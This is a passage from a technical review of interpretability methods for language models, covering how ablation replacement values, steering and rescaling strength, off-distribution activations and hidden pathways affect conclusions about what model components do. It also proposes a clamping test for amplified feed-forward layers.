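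Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation typically offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging. The paper also describes it as 30 per cent of the compensation, which would be a different quantity. They suggest keeping the normalisation divisor at its original value during a removal, which eliminates this offset. Counting changes in the top answer also avoids it, for the same reason as with amplification.

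### What to put in place of a removed component

Setting α to zero is one of several ways to remove a component. These methods delete different information, and each can put the model into different kinds of unusual states.

| Replacement | What the model loses | How ordinary the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component adds, including what it adds on every prompt | Often the largest change in the stream's length |
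| Average over a dataset | Whatever differs between the prompts in the dataset | Closer in length, though the component may never output the average itself |
| Output from another prompt | Information about the current prompt, with the other prompt's information in its place | An ordinary output, but possibly at odds with the rest of the stream |
| Constant that minimises loss | Whatever differs between prompts, as with the average | Compatible with the rest of the network on average, but possibly a value the component never outputs |

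Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, illustrate the first difference with a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm was known because a compiler had built it. The transformer calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zeroing that connection removes the position information and breaks the algorithm. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, because the two values are identical, so this test makes a necessary connection look irrelevant.

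The same ambiguity affects experiments on facts. If every prompt asks for a capital, an FFN's average output may promote city names in general. Zeroing the FFN removes that general push, so "Warsaw" can become less likely even if the FFN stores nothing about Poland. Replacing its output with the average over prompts about many countries would keep the push toward cities and remove only what is specific to Poland. Dai and colleagues zeroed knowledge neurons, and ParamMute zeroed FFNs, so their results could partly reflect the loss of a general push like this one.

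Results can vary widely with how components are removed. Miller and colleagues re-examined a circuit, a small set of components that is supposed to perform a task without the rest of the model. Earlier researchers had replaced everything outside the circuit with averages and found that the circuit preserved 87 per cent of the right answer's lead over the wrong one. When Miller and colleagues used other replacement values, removed connections instead of whole components, or changed which token positions were affected, the scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent.

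McGrath and colleagues prefer to replace a component's output with one from another prompt because such outputs occur naturally. But these outputs can still be misleading outside their usual context. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish between deleting information about the current prompt and "spoofing", where the replacement makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or gives them contradictory information. Their method replaces the component's output with the constant that, on average across the task, keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's average output.

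One comparison of these methods used GPT-2 Small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median head or FFN, the loss from replacing its output with the best constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss from replacing it with zero, 17.7 per cent of the loss from using an output borrowed from another prompt, and 33.0 per cent of the loss from using its average output. Borrowed outputs therefore tended to do more harm than averages, perhaps because they brought in the other prompt's names.

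Li and Janson attribute all of the avoidable loss to spoofing. That seems too strong for zeroing, because the best constant can also preserve a useful effect that the component has on every prompt, such as making names more likely. Removing that effect would raise the loss without spoofing. Still, most of the damage from zeroing a typical component on this task did not come from losing information about the particular sentence.

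The replacement value can also affect where researchers locate factual recall. In causal tracing, they disguise the subject of a prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, restore one group of components to its original outputs, and measure how much of the right answer's lost probability returns. Researchers usually disguise the subject by adding random noise to its embeddings, but Li and Janson used a trained constant. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise.

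The peak is higher partly because the researchers trained the constant to make the restoration as successful as possible. The same training should have raised the figures for the middle layers, but those are lower, which suggests that noise made some layers seem more involved in recall than they are.

### Whether conclusions survive a different replacement

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether replacing a component's output with the average instead of zero changes a study's conclusions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions. To find each task's circuit, they scored every component on 1,000 examples and selected those that ranked in the top 10 per cent for at least half of the examples. They did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients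 to estimate how much a component's response to a changed prompt affects the answer.

The table shows averages over models and tasks. "Necessity" is the accuracy lost by removing the circuit minus the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and type, as a fraction of the intact model's accuracy. The "specificity gap" is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed minus the accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is removed, in percentage points.

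| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, average | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and FFNs, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and FFNs, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Both replacements support the main conclusions that circuits made of whole heads and FFNs are barely specific to their tasks and that circuits made of neurons are much more specific. The choice of scoring method mattered far more than the choice of replacement, changing the necessity of heads and FFNs about fivefold. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and FFNs had an overlap of only 0.23 on the measure used for the H-neuron sets. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

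This is compatible with Li and Janson's much larger differences between replacements. They measured the loss from removing one component, whereas Li and Subramani compared sets of components, so damage common to both sets cancels out. Some of the agreement may also arise because the removals were so severe. In the two Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits were almost entirely FFNs and included most of the 26 in each model. Few abilities would survive the removal of that many FFNs, whatever replaced them. The neuron results are better evidence because those removals were more selective.

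Because the larger components have low specificity, it is even more important to check FFN removals on tasks that need little recall, such as mathematics, where performance fell in ParamMute.

### Later reactions to amplification

Later components can also counteract an increase. Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, added it to the stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. One head in GPT-2 Medium then had a smaller direct effect on the correct word, as if its contribution had already been made, and the effect shrank further when they added three or five times the output. For other heads, the effect grew or the response differed between tokens.

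Rescaling a head changes the input to later heads, though not its own, and some of those later heads may do the same job. If they contribute less in response, amplification will understate what the first head can do. This could be one reason Yu and colleagues raised the share of memorised answers by only 7 points when they amplified their memory head, although they didn't test for it.

The most detailed measurements of strong interventions come from steering, which adds a fixed vector at a chosen strength. Rescaling instead adds (α − 1)·c, where c is the component's own output on the current prompt, so α = 10 adds nine extra copies of c. Because c changes in direction and length from token to token, steering results apply to rescaling only where the reasoning behind them doesn't depend on the vector being fixed.

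### Preference and text quality

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, distinguish between changing what a model favours and damaging its ability to answer. They encouraged traits such as power-seeking in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using either steering vectors or small trained changes to the weights. Each question came with two answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. With P₁ and P₂ as the probabilities of the two answers, they calculated

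preference = log(P₁ / P₂)

utility = log((P₁ + P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂))

Suppose a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.60 and "Kraków" 0.30. Its preference for "Warsaw" is 0.69 and its utility is 2.20. If an intervention cuts the probabilities to 0.06 and 0.03, the preference stays at 0.69 but the utility drops to −2.31. The NLL of "Warsaw" rises from 0.51 to 2.81, which a reader could easily mistake for a shift away from that answer. Reporting both preference and utility would have made the NLL experiments on FFNs much easier to interpret. A weakness of the utility measure is that it counts every other response as a failure, including "I don't know" and a correct answer in different words.

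At low strengths, preference changed almost in proportion to the strength, and at high strengths it levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions before it also levelled off. Xu and colleagues explain this by assuming that ordinary streams lie on or near a "manifold", a limited region of the space of possible streams, and that later layers become less reliable as a stream moves away from it. They model reliability as

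D(s) = (1 + (s − s₀)² / L)^(−p)

where s₀ is the strength at which the stream is closest to the manifold, and L and p determine how quickly reliability declines. Utility is then a constant multiple of D(s) plus an offset, and preference is (a·s + b)·D(s) plus an offset.

These formulas explained more than 95 per cent of the variation in most settings. But D has separate values of s₀, L and p for positive and negative strengths, so the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and could fit many smooth shapes. The team also assumed that the manifold exists and did not measure how far the streams were from it.

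Normalisation alone can produce the same kind of curve. Take a stream of length H and add s copies of a vector of length V at right angles to it. After normalisation, the original stream's part has shrunk by the factor

1 / √(1 + s²·V²/H²)

This is exactly D(s) with s₀ = 0, L = H²/V² and p = ½. The added vector's part is proportional to s·D(s), which rises almost linearly and then levels off, as preference did. So the decline in quality could come from the added vector crowding out everything else during normalisation, even if no manifold is involved. Fitted values of p near one half would favour this simpler explanation. A better test would compare vectors of equal length at equal angles to the stream, because the crowding out would be the same for all of them, while departure from the manifold could differ.

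The account applies fairly directly to rescaling. Xu and colleagues' experiments replaced the matrix W at the end of an FFN with W + s·ΔW. Multiplying the FFN's output by α is the same operation with ΔW = W and s = α − 1. But they trained ΔW to promote a trait, so their measurements don't show how preference would respond to more of the FFN's existing output.

### Small and large strengths

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse the two ends of the curve mathematically. For low strengths, they use a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. They prove that steering raises its average NLL by about

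½ × variance × s²

where the variance measures how unevenly the vector shifts the logits of likely next words. There is no term proportional to s because training has already minimised the loss, so a small step in either direction initially costs almost nothing. In eleven real language models, the average NLL on a million tokens of web text also followed a U shape around zero strength.

A similar argument should hold for α. Multiplying an FFN's output by α is equivalent to multiplying its output weights by α, and training has already adjusted those weights. In a fully trained model, the average NLL on text like the training data should therefore be lowest near α = 1 and rise roughly with (α − 1)². By that rule, α = 1.25 does one-sixteenth as much general damage as α = 2. But the effect on a particular kind of answer can grow in proportion to α − 1, so at α = 1.25 it would be a quarter as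 large as at α = 2. Small changes would then produce more of the intended effect per unit of damage, which is a good reason to test values close to 1. The rule is only approximate because real training doesn't reach a perfect minimum.

The rule also fails at high strengths, where the NLL levels off. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as s grows, normalisation eventually removes everything except the steering vector, so the prompt no longer influences the next word and only words the vector promotes remain likely. When they steered models toward joy at a strength of 200, the most probable next words included "happiness" and "laughter". These words show what the vector promotes, but not that the models were still using the concept to answer the prompt.

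With rescaling, the prompt still has some influence on the prediction, because the amplified vector depends on the prompt. As α grows, however, the prediction approaches what the output matrix would produce from that vector alone. In Yang's measurements, α = 10 already comes close to this limit for a typical FFN near the top of the network. Training shapes an FFN's output to be added to many others, so on its own it will often predict text badly.

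When a component in a lower layer is rescaled, the outcome also depends on how later layers respond to the distorted stream. Lengthening the stream reduces how far those layers can turn it. In the earlier example, α = 10 turned the stream by 52 degrees and lengthened it from 10.2 to 22.4. A later layer that adds a vector of length 2 at right angles would turn a stream of the original length by 11.1 degrees, but the lengthened one by only 5.1 degrees. Scaling the whole stream back to its usual length would restore the later layers' influence without undoing the 52-degree turn. This should improve the text if those layers tend to correct the distortion, but it could make the text worse if they react to the unfamiliar direction by adding unsuitable vectors, because the extra length limits the damage those vectors do.

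## When off-distribution activations give the right answer by the wrong route

An intervention can produce the answer a researcher expects through computation that the model never performs on ordinary text. If amplifying an FFN makes a model answer "Warsaw", the FFN may have strengthened the model's normal recall, or it may have activated a later neuron that is inactive on ordinary text and happens to promote "Warsaw". A researcher can't distinguish these cases from the output alone. Most research on this problem concerns interventions other than rescaling, but much of the reasoning applies to any change in a model's internal state.

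### Natural values in an unnatural combination

The proof by Grant and colleagues that swapping coordinates can create an unnatural state is short. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r, with positions measured from its centre. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. A researcher who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gets (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

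√(r² + r²) = √2·r

or about 1.41 times the radius. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes rule this out.

Rescaling can push activations off-distribution even if each neuron can take any value in its normal range regardless of the others. If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 3 on ordinary text, doubling an activation of 2 gives 4, which is out of range.

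Grant and colleagues then measured how far three common methods move the states of Llama models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states for two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder describes a state with a small number of active features and rebuilds the state from them.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions in a state carry a piece of information, then copies the values along those directions from one prompt to another.

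They compared the altered states with the natural states that each method should reproduce, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, it was larger than the distance between two sets of natural states. This shows that divergence is common, but not that it changed anyone's conclusions.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

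Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. Suppose two coordinates rise and fall together on natural inputs, as in the states (1, 1) and (5, 5), and later layers use the exact value of the first but only the sign of the second. The state (5, 1) never occurs naturally, but an intervention that creates it gives the same output as (5, 5).

Pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind but influences the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that adds the outputs of three hidden units and chooses class A if the total is above zero. The intervention adds the difference between the two class averages to class B states to turn them into class A states.

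| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, example 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, example 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both examples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, example 1, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, example 2, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now assigns both altered states to class A, as intended, but it does so for example 1 only through unit 3, which no natural state activates.

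Grant and colleagues attribute the whole effect to this hidden unit, although example 2 succeeds through unit 1, which class A also uses. They suggest moving each altered state to the nearest point between the natural class A states and checking whether the effect survives. This moves both altered states to the midpoint between the two class A examples, where the total is zero. The success through unit 1 therefore fails the check as well, because a point between two natural states isn't necessarily one the network handles normally.

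A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a context value pushes the output toward a third class. After the intervention on example 1, any context value above 0.75 produces that class, while natural states need a value above 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would miss this difference.

Whether a divergence undermines a claim depends on what the claim is about. Huang and colleagues' removal of eight FFNs can support the claim that a model without them follows documents more closely, even if the removal puts the network in a very unusual state, because that claim is about the altered model. An unusual state is a serious problem for the claim that those FFNs normally supply remembered answers, since that claim is about the unaltered model. Similarly, a change to a layer's input that leaves its total output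 the same doesn't undermine a claim about the layer as a whole, but it does undermine a claim about what each weight in the layer contributes.

### Training an intervention to stay close to natural states

DAS normally learns its directions from a single goal, which is that the model should give the answer the copied information implies. Grant and colleagues added a second goal. For each altered state h, they averaged natural states that already had the intended combination of values. With t as this average, they penalised

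½·‖h − t‖² − ½·cos(h, t)

The first term grows as h moves away from the target, and the second lowers the loss when h points in the same direction as the target. In a 7-billion-parameter model derived from Llama, giving this loss a small weight brought the altered states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy.

In an artificial task with ten classes, training only on a version of this loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99 per cent in both cases. Across 30 training runs, a 0.1 increase in distance was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in accuracy when the team applied the learned directions to other classes.

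The loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and a state close to natural ones can still activate a hidden unit. The loss also requires trainable parameters, such as the directions that DAS adjusts. Rescaling with a fixed α has none, so the nearest equivalent is to choose an α closer to 1.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already disagreed about how often such pathways matter in real models. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) described how a learned direction can combine a disconnected direction, which differs between prompts but has no effect on the output, with an unrelated dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies on natural inputs.

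Their toy network copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, and computes

output = 0·(unit 1) + 2·(unit 2) + 1·(unit 3)

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in information from a run on 5, along the direction that mixes units 1 and 2 equally. This adds 2 to both units, so unit 2 now has the value 2 and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. A successful copy should give that output, but here it came through a unit that is zero on every natural input.

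The team found the same pattern in factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, such as the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum stand, and trained DAS to find a direction in an FFN's activations that would switch one answer to the other when patched. The patches often worked, but not after the team removed the disconnected part of the direction. Copying the FFN's entire natural activation had almost no effect. The team also proved that every such patch has an equivalent edit to the FFN's weights. This helps explain how ROME, the editing method that Niu and colleagues criticised, can change a fact in a layer that doesn't store it.

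Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. They consider an FFN that a task doesn't use but that sits between two components communicating through the residual stream. The FFN reads the stream, so its activations vary with the message. It typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so some pattern of activations can write almost any vector, including the message. Together, these two properties make the problem possible. They recommend intervening on the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the altered state.

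Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that the geometry will be common but reject the word "illusion". Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They see these cases as ordinary facts about how networks spread information over many units. They point out that even unit 3, obviously the right place to intervene in the toy network, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. When they copy only what is left of that direction, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

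This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining direction. If that direction has unit length, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5 and unit 3 passes. But the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2 also passes, because the toy network has only one output number and everything relevant to it lies along a single line. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is good.

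Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. On sentences about Mary and John, the FFN direction in GPT-2 Small reduced the right name's lead by 46.7 per cent but changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers. They consider this a failure to find anything, since similar methods reach about 85 per cent in their own work. In the factual experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that always produces "Rome" would pass that test without revealing anything about how the model represents cities.

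That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about recall from those directions. The warning still applies to people who edit or patch facts, because the answers did change at FFNs that normally contributed almost nothing to them. The exchange left open how often this happens when the researcher isn't looking for it, and neither side could measure that without knowing the true route behind each success.

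### Building the wrong route on purpose

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by adding wrong routes to real models. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In one, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

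Each planted unit reads the normalised input x of a later FFN and computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

where u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt, by 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt in the benchmark, and the model's answers are unchanged. An intervention that pushes the state past the threshold switches the unit on. Half of the 24 units in each configuration read directions in which natural states vary a lot, so an intervention can reach them by overshooting. The other half read directions in which natural states hardly vary.

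The planted units either wrote directly to the residual stream, drove a single existing neuron, drove 64 neurons, or drove 128 neurons while keeping each within its normal range. Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the planted units on and off, and labeled it as succeeding through the wrong mechanism if it succeeded only with the units on. In total, they tested 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

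### Distance fails as a warning, and clamping partly works

On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through the planted route usually produced states closer to natural ones than real successes did. Distance from nearby natural states, an obvious warning sign, therefore picked out the wrong mechanism among successful interventions with an AUC of only 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change was often enough to trigger the planted units, while the model's own mechanism needed a larger one.

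Their alternative looks at what happens after the intervention. For each neuron in the later FFNs, they recorded the range of its activation on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 per cent at each end. They then repeated the intervention while clamping every later neuron to its range, one layer at a time. The score is

(lead before clamping − lead after clamping) / typical natural lead

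with negative values set to zero. If "she" leads by 4 logits after the intervention and by 1 with clamping, and its typical natural lead is 3, the score is 1. The intervention then relied on out-of-range activity for as much of the lead as a natural prompt usually provides.

The table shows the range of AUCs across all models and both tasks, again for successful interventions only. For the last column, Liu and Chen moved each later layer's activity to the nearest natural pattern and then clamped it.

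| Planted route | Distance from natural states | Clamping | Natural pattern, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes directly to the stream | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Drives one neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Drives 64 neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Drives 128 neurons within their ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the top row are close to guaranteed. A planted unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping switches it off, which is almost the same operation that produced the label. The bottom row is a harder test because each neuron behaves normally on its own and only the combination is unnatural. Clamping did well there only for GPT-2 on verb agreement. Moving to a natural pattern first helped on the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen, but no method worked reliably on pronouns in Qwen.

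Distance is still a popular check for off-distribution artefacts. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) rules them out in Gemma 3 partly because the altered states had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. But 95 per cent of pairs of natural states had a similarity of at least 0.997, so a value just above 0.99 could still be unusual. When natural states are all this similar, very small angles between them may carry the information that matters. The paper also found that the interventions had an effect at only some token positions, although the divergence was similar at all of them. This is better evidence against general disruption than the similarity score.

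*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, applies Grant and colleagues' categories automatically. It flags an altered activation if its distance from the average, adjusted for natural variation, is above 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch changes the result by at least 10 per cent of the original difference, and harmless otherwise. But a large effect could just as well come from the model's normal mechanism. The distance threshold may also be far too low. For a typical natural activation with 4,096 independent dimensions, this distance is about 64, so the library would flag nearly everything unless it corrects for dimension.

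### Searching for an intervention can find the wrong route

Interventions that involve a search are more likely to use hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted units, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those units, except in the family that kept every neuron in range. Training rewards only the right answer, and the planted route was often the easier way to get it.

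In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later FFNs during training cut the share of successes that depended on planted units from nearly all to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 to 87–89 per cent. This loss penalises the consequences of the altered state, whereas Grant and colleagues' loss penalises the altered state's own distance from natural activity.

One of Liu and Chen's results is closer to amplification because it involved no search for planted units. They trained DAS on the unmodified model, then multiplied its change by 0.2 to 4 in models with planted units. In the three families other than the in-range one, 31 to 77 per cent of the pronoun successes depended mainly on those units, compared with 2 to 24 per cent of the verb-agreement successes. This shows that a direction that works normally can start working by a different route when a researcher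 makes the change too large. The rates are not estimates for ordinary models, because Liu and Chen had placed the thresholds just beyond the natural range.

### Unmodified models

The standard interventions were copying a whole state, adding a mean difference and using DAS. At most 0.8 per cent of their successes had a clamping score above 1 in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B.

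Liu and Chen also tried a version of DAS that couldn't use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the main directions in which natural states vary. Any success under this restriction might come from a hidden pathway. In Pythia 6.9B, with one main direction excluded, this version succeeded 2,232 times and never scored above 1, so the model's normal information probably extends beyond the excluded directions.

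In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 verb-agreement successes had a score above 1 with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30 per cent. For pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases arose from changes at the last token and involved normally active neurons outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on out-of-range activity, because later layers may react to the clamped neurons in ways unrelated to the original intervention.

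The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of their normal range. In models with planted units, a score above 1 caught 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism in the three more visible families, but at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed in range. If unmodified GPT-2 often relied on unnatural combinations of normal activations, this test would almost never detect it.

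### Moving altered states back toward natural ones

A researcher can try to repair unnatural states instead of detecting them. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion residual-stream states from web text, taken from the middle layer of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Like image generators, these diffusion models learn what real examples look like by learning to remove noise from them.

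To repair a steered state z, the method mixes it with random noise ε,

z_noisy = (1 − t)·z + t·ε

and the diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 steps. With t = 0.5, the value Luo and colleagues used, the noise hides much of the detail, and the diffusion model fills it in with something typical. A larger t repairs more but preserves less of the original state. Applying the same treatment to ordinary states in the 8-billion-parameter model raised its loss by only 0.05, compared with 0.20 for rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder.

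The repair made steered text more fluent at the same strength of the intended effect, both for 500 sparse autoencoder features and for three personality traits. In one example, steering toward the language of scientific testing made the model repeat "the determination of the method" in a loop. After the repair, the model wrote a normal sentence about following official testing methods, but it still didn't properly answer the question.

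The gain in fluency fits Xu and colleagues' assumption that later layers work less reliably on unnatural states. Part of the gain could also come from restoring the state's normal length. Researchers could check this by shortening the steered state without denoising it.

An effect that survives the repair would be the most useful result for a claim about mechanisms, since it would no longer require an obviously unnatural state at that position. But the effect could still come through the wrong route. The diffusion model learned what states look like in general, not which state belongs to a particular prompt, so it might turn a steered state into one that is natural for a different text. It also treats each token separately, so it can't detect a combination of states across tokens that never occurs. Liu and Chen's successes that came through the wrong mechanism tended to be the ones closest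 to natural states.

If the effect disappears, the result is just as hard to interpret, because the noise may have erased the relevant information along with the unnatural part. Applying the same repair to an unaltered state that carries the same information would show how much of the effect the noise alone removes.

### What carries over to rescaling

None of these experiments multiplied an FFN's output, and most concerned grammar and pronouns. Makelov and colleagues studied facts, but they used learned directions. Adjusting a single factor α offers far fewer ways to activate a hidden pathway than adjusting a direction with thousands of numbers. But researchers often search before they rescale. Yu and colleagues chose heads and factors by their effect on the answers, and such a search could favour a component that works by an unusual route.

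Large factors are the greater concern because they deliberately push activations outside their normal range. In the earlier normalisation example, a later neuron that activates only when the FFN's share of its input exceeds 0.5 would stay inactive until α reached about 2.9. It would play no part in a test at α = 2, but the result at α = 10 could depend on it entirely. Hidden pathways like this could explain why some curves over α bend sharply or reverse, but so could general damage to the model.

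Rescaling can also disturb a balance between components. Grant and colleagues describe a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½·(h₃ + h₄)

where h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs and so cancel out. If all four values are 1, y is 1. Removing h₂ raises y to 2, doubling it gives 0, and multiplying it by ten gives −8. A researcher could conclude that h₂ controls the decision, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect it on natural inputs. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real model, as Grant and colleagues note, but the late FFNs that push against the leading word come close enough to make this a practical worry.

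### A proposed clamping test for a tenfold FFN

Liu and Chen's test could help to interpret an amplified FFN, though none of the papers above carried out the experiment proposed here. It would use conflicts in which the intact model gives the document's answer, "Kraków", although its memory favours "Warsaw".

1. Multiply one FFN's output by ten and keep the questions on which the answer switches to the remembered one.
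2. Run the unmodified model on many other prompts that it answers with "Warsaw" from memory, and record the normal range of every neuron in the later FFNs.
3. Repeat the amplification while clamping those later neurons to their ranges. Leave the amplified FFN itself alone.
4. Measure how much of the lead of "Warsaw" over "Kraków" disappears, relative to its typical lead in the unmodified runs.

If "Warsaw" leads by 6 logits at α = 10 and by 1 with clamping, and its typical lead is 4, the score is 1.25. The tenfold result would then be weak evidence about normal recall. A score near zero would rule out strong reliance on out-of-range neurons, but not on unusual combinations of neurons or on changes in attention. The ranges are also harder to measure for facts than for pronouns, because every answer needs its own large set of prompts. Pooling different answers would widen the ranges and weaken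 the test.

Repeating the measurement at α = 1, 1.25, 2 and 4 would show where out-of-range activity begins to matter. At α = 1 the score should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the clamping is disrupting the model. Planting a few silent units that push toward "Warsaw" would show whether the test can detect a wrong route in this setting.

The clamping test would need two changes to suit Sun and colleagues' experiment. Because they amplified five FFNs together, the test should also clamp the neurons in those layers before multiplying their output by ten, to separate the effect of distorted input from that of amplification. And because they measured the NLL of whole responses instead of a choice between two answers, the test should measure the share of the NLL increase that clamping removes. If the NLL rose from 0.5 to 2.5 and clamping brought it down to 1.0, three-quarters of the increase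 would depend on out-of-range activity. The remaining quarter might still not reflect stored facts, because normalisation can shrink the document's contribution while every later neuron stays in range. An FFN in the last layer has no later neurons to clamp, so the test would show no problem at α = 10 whatever the amplified vector contained.
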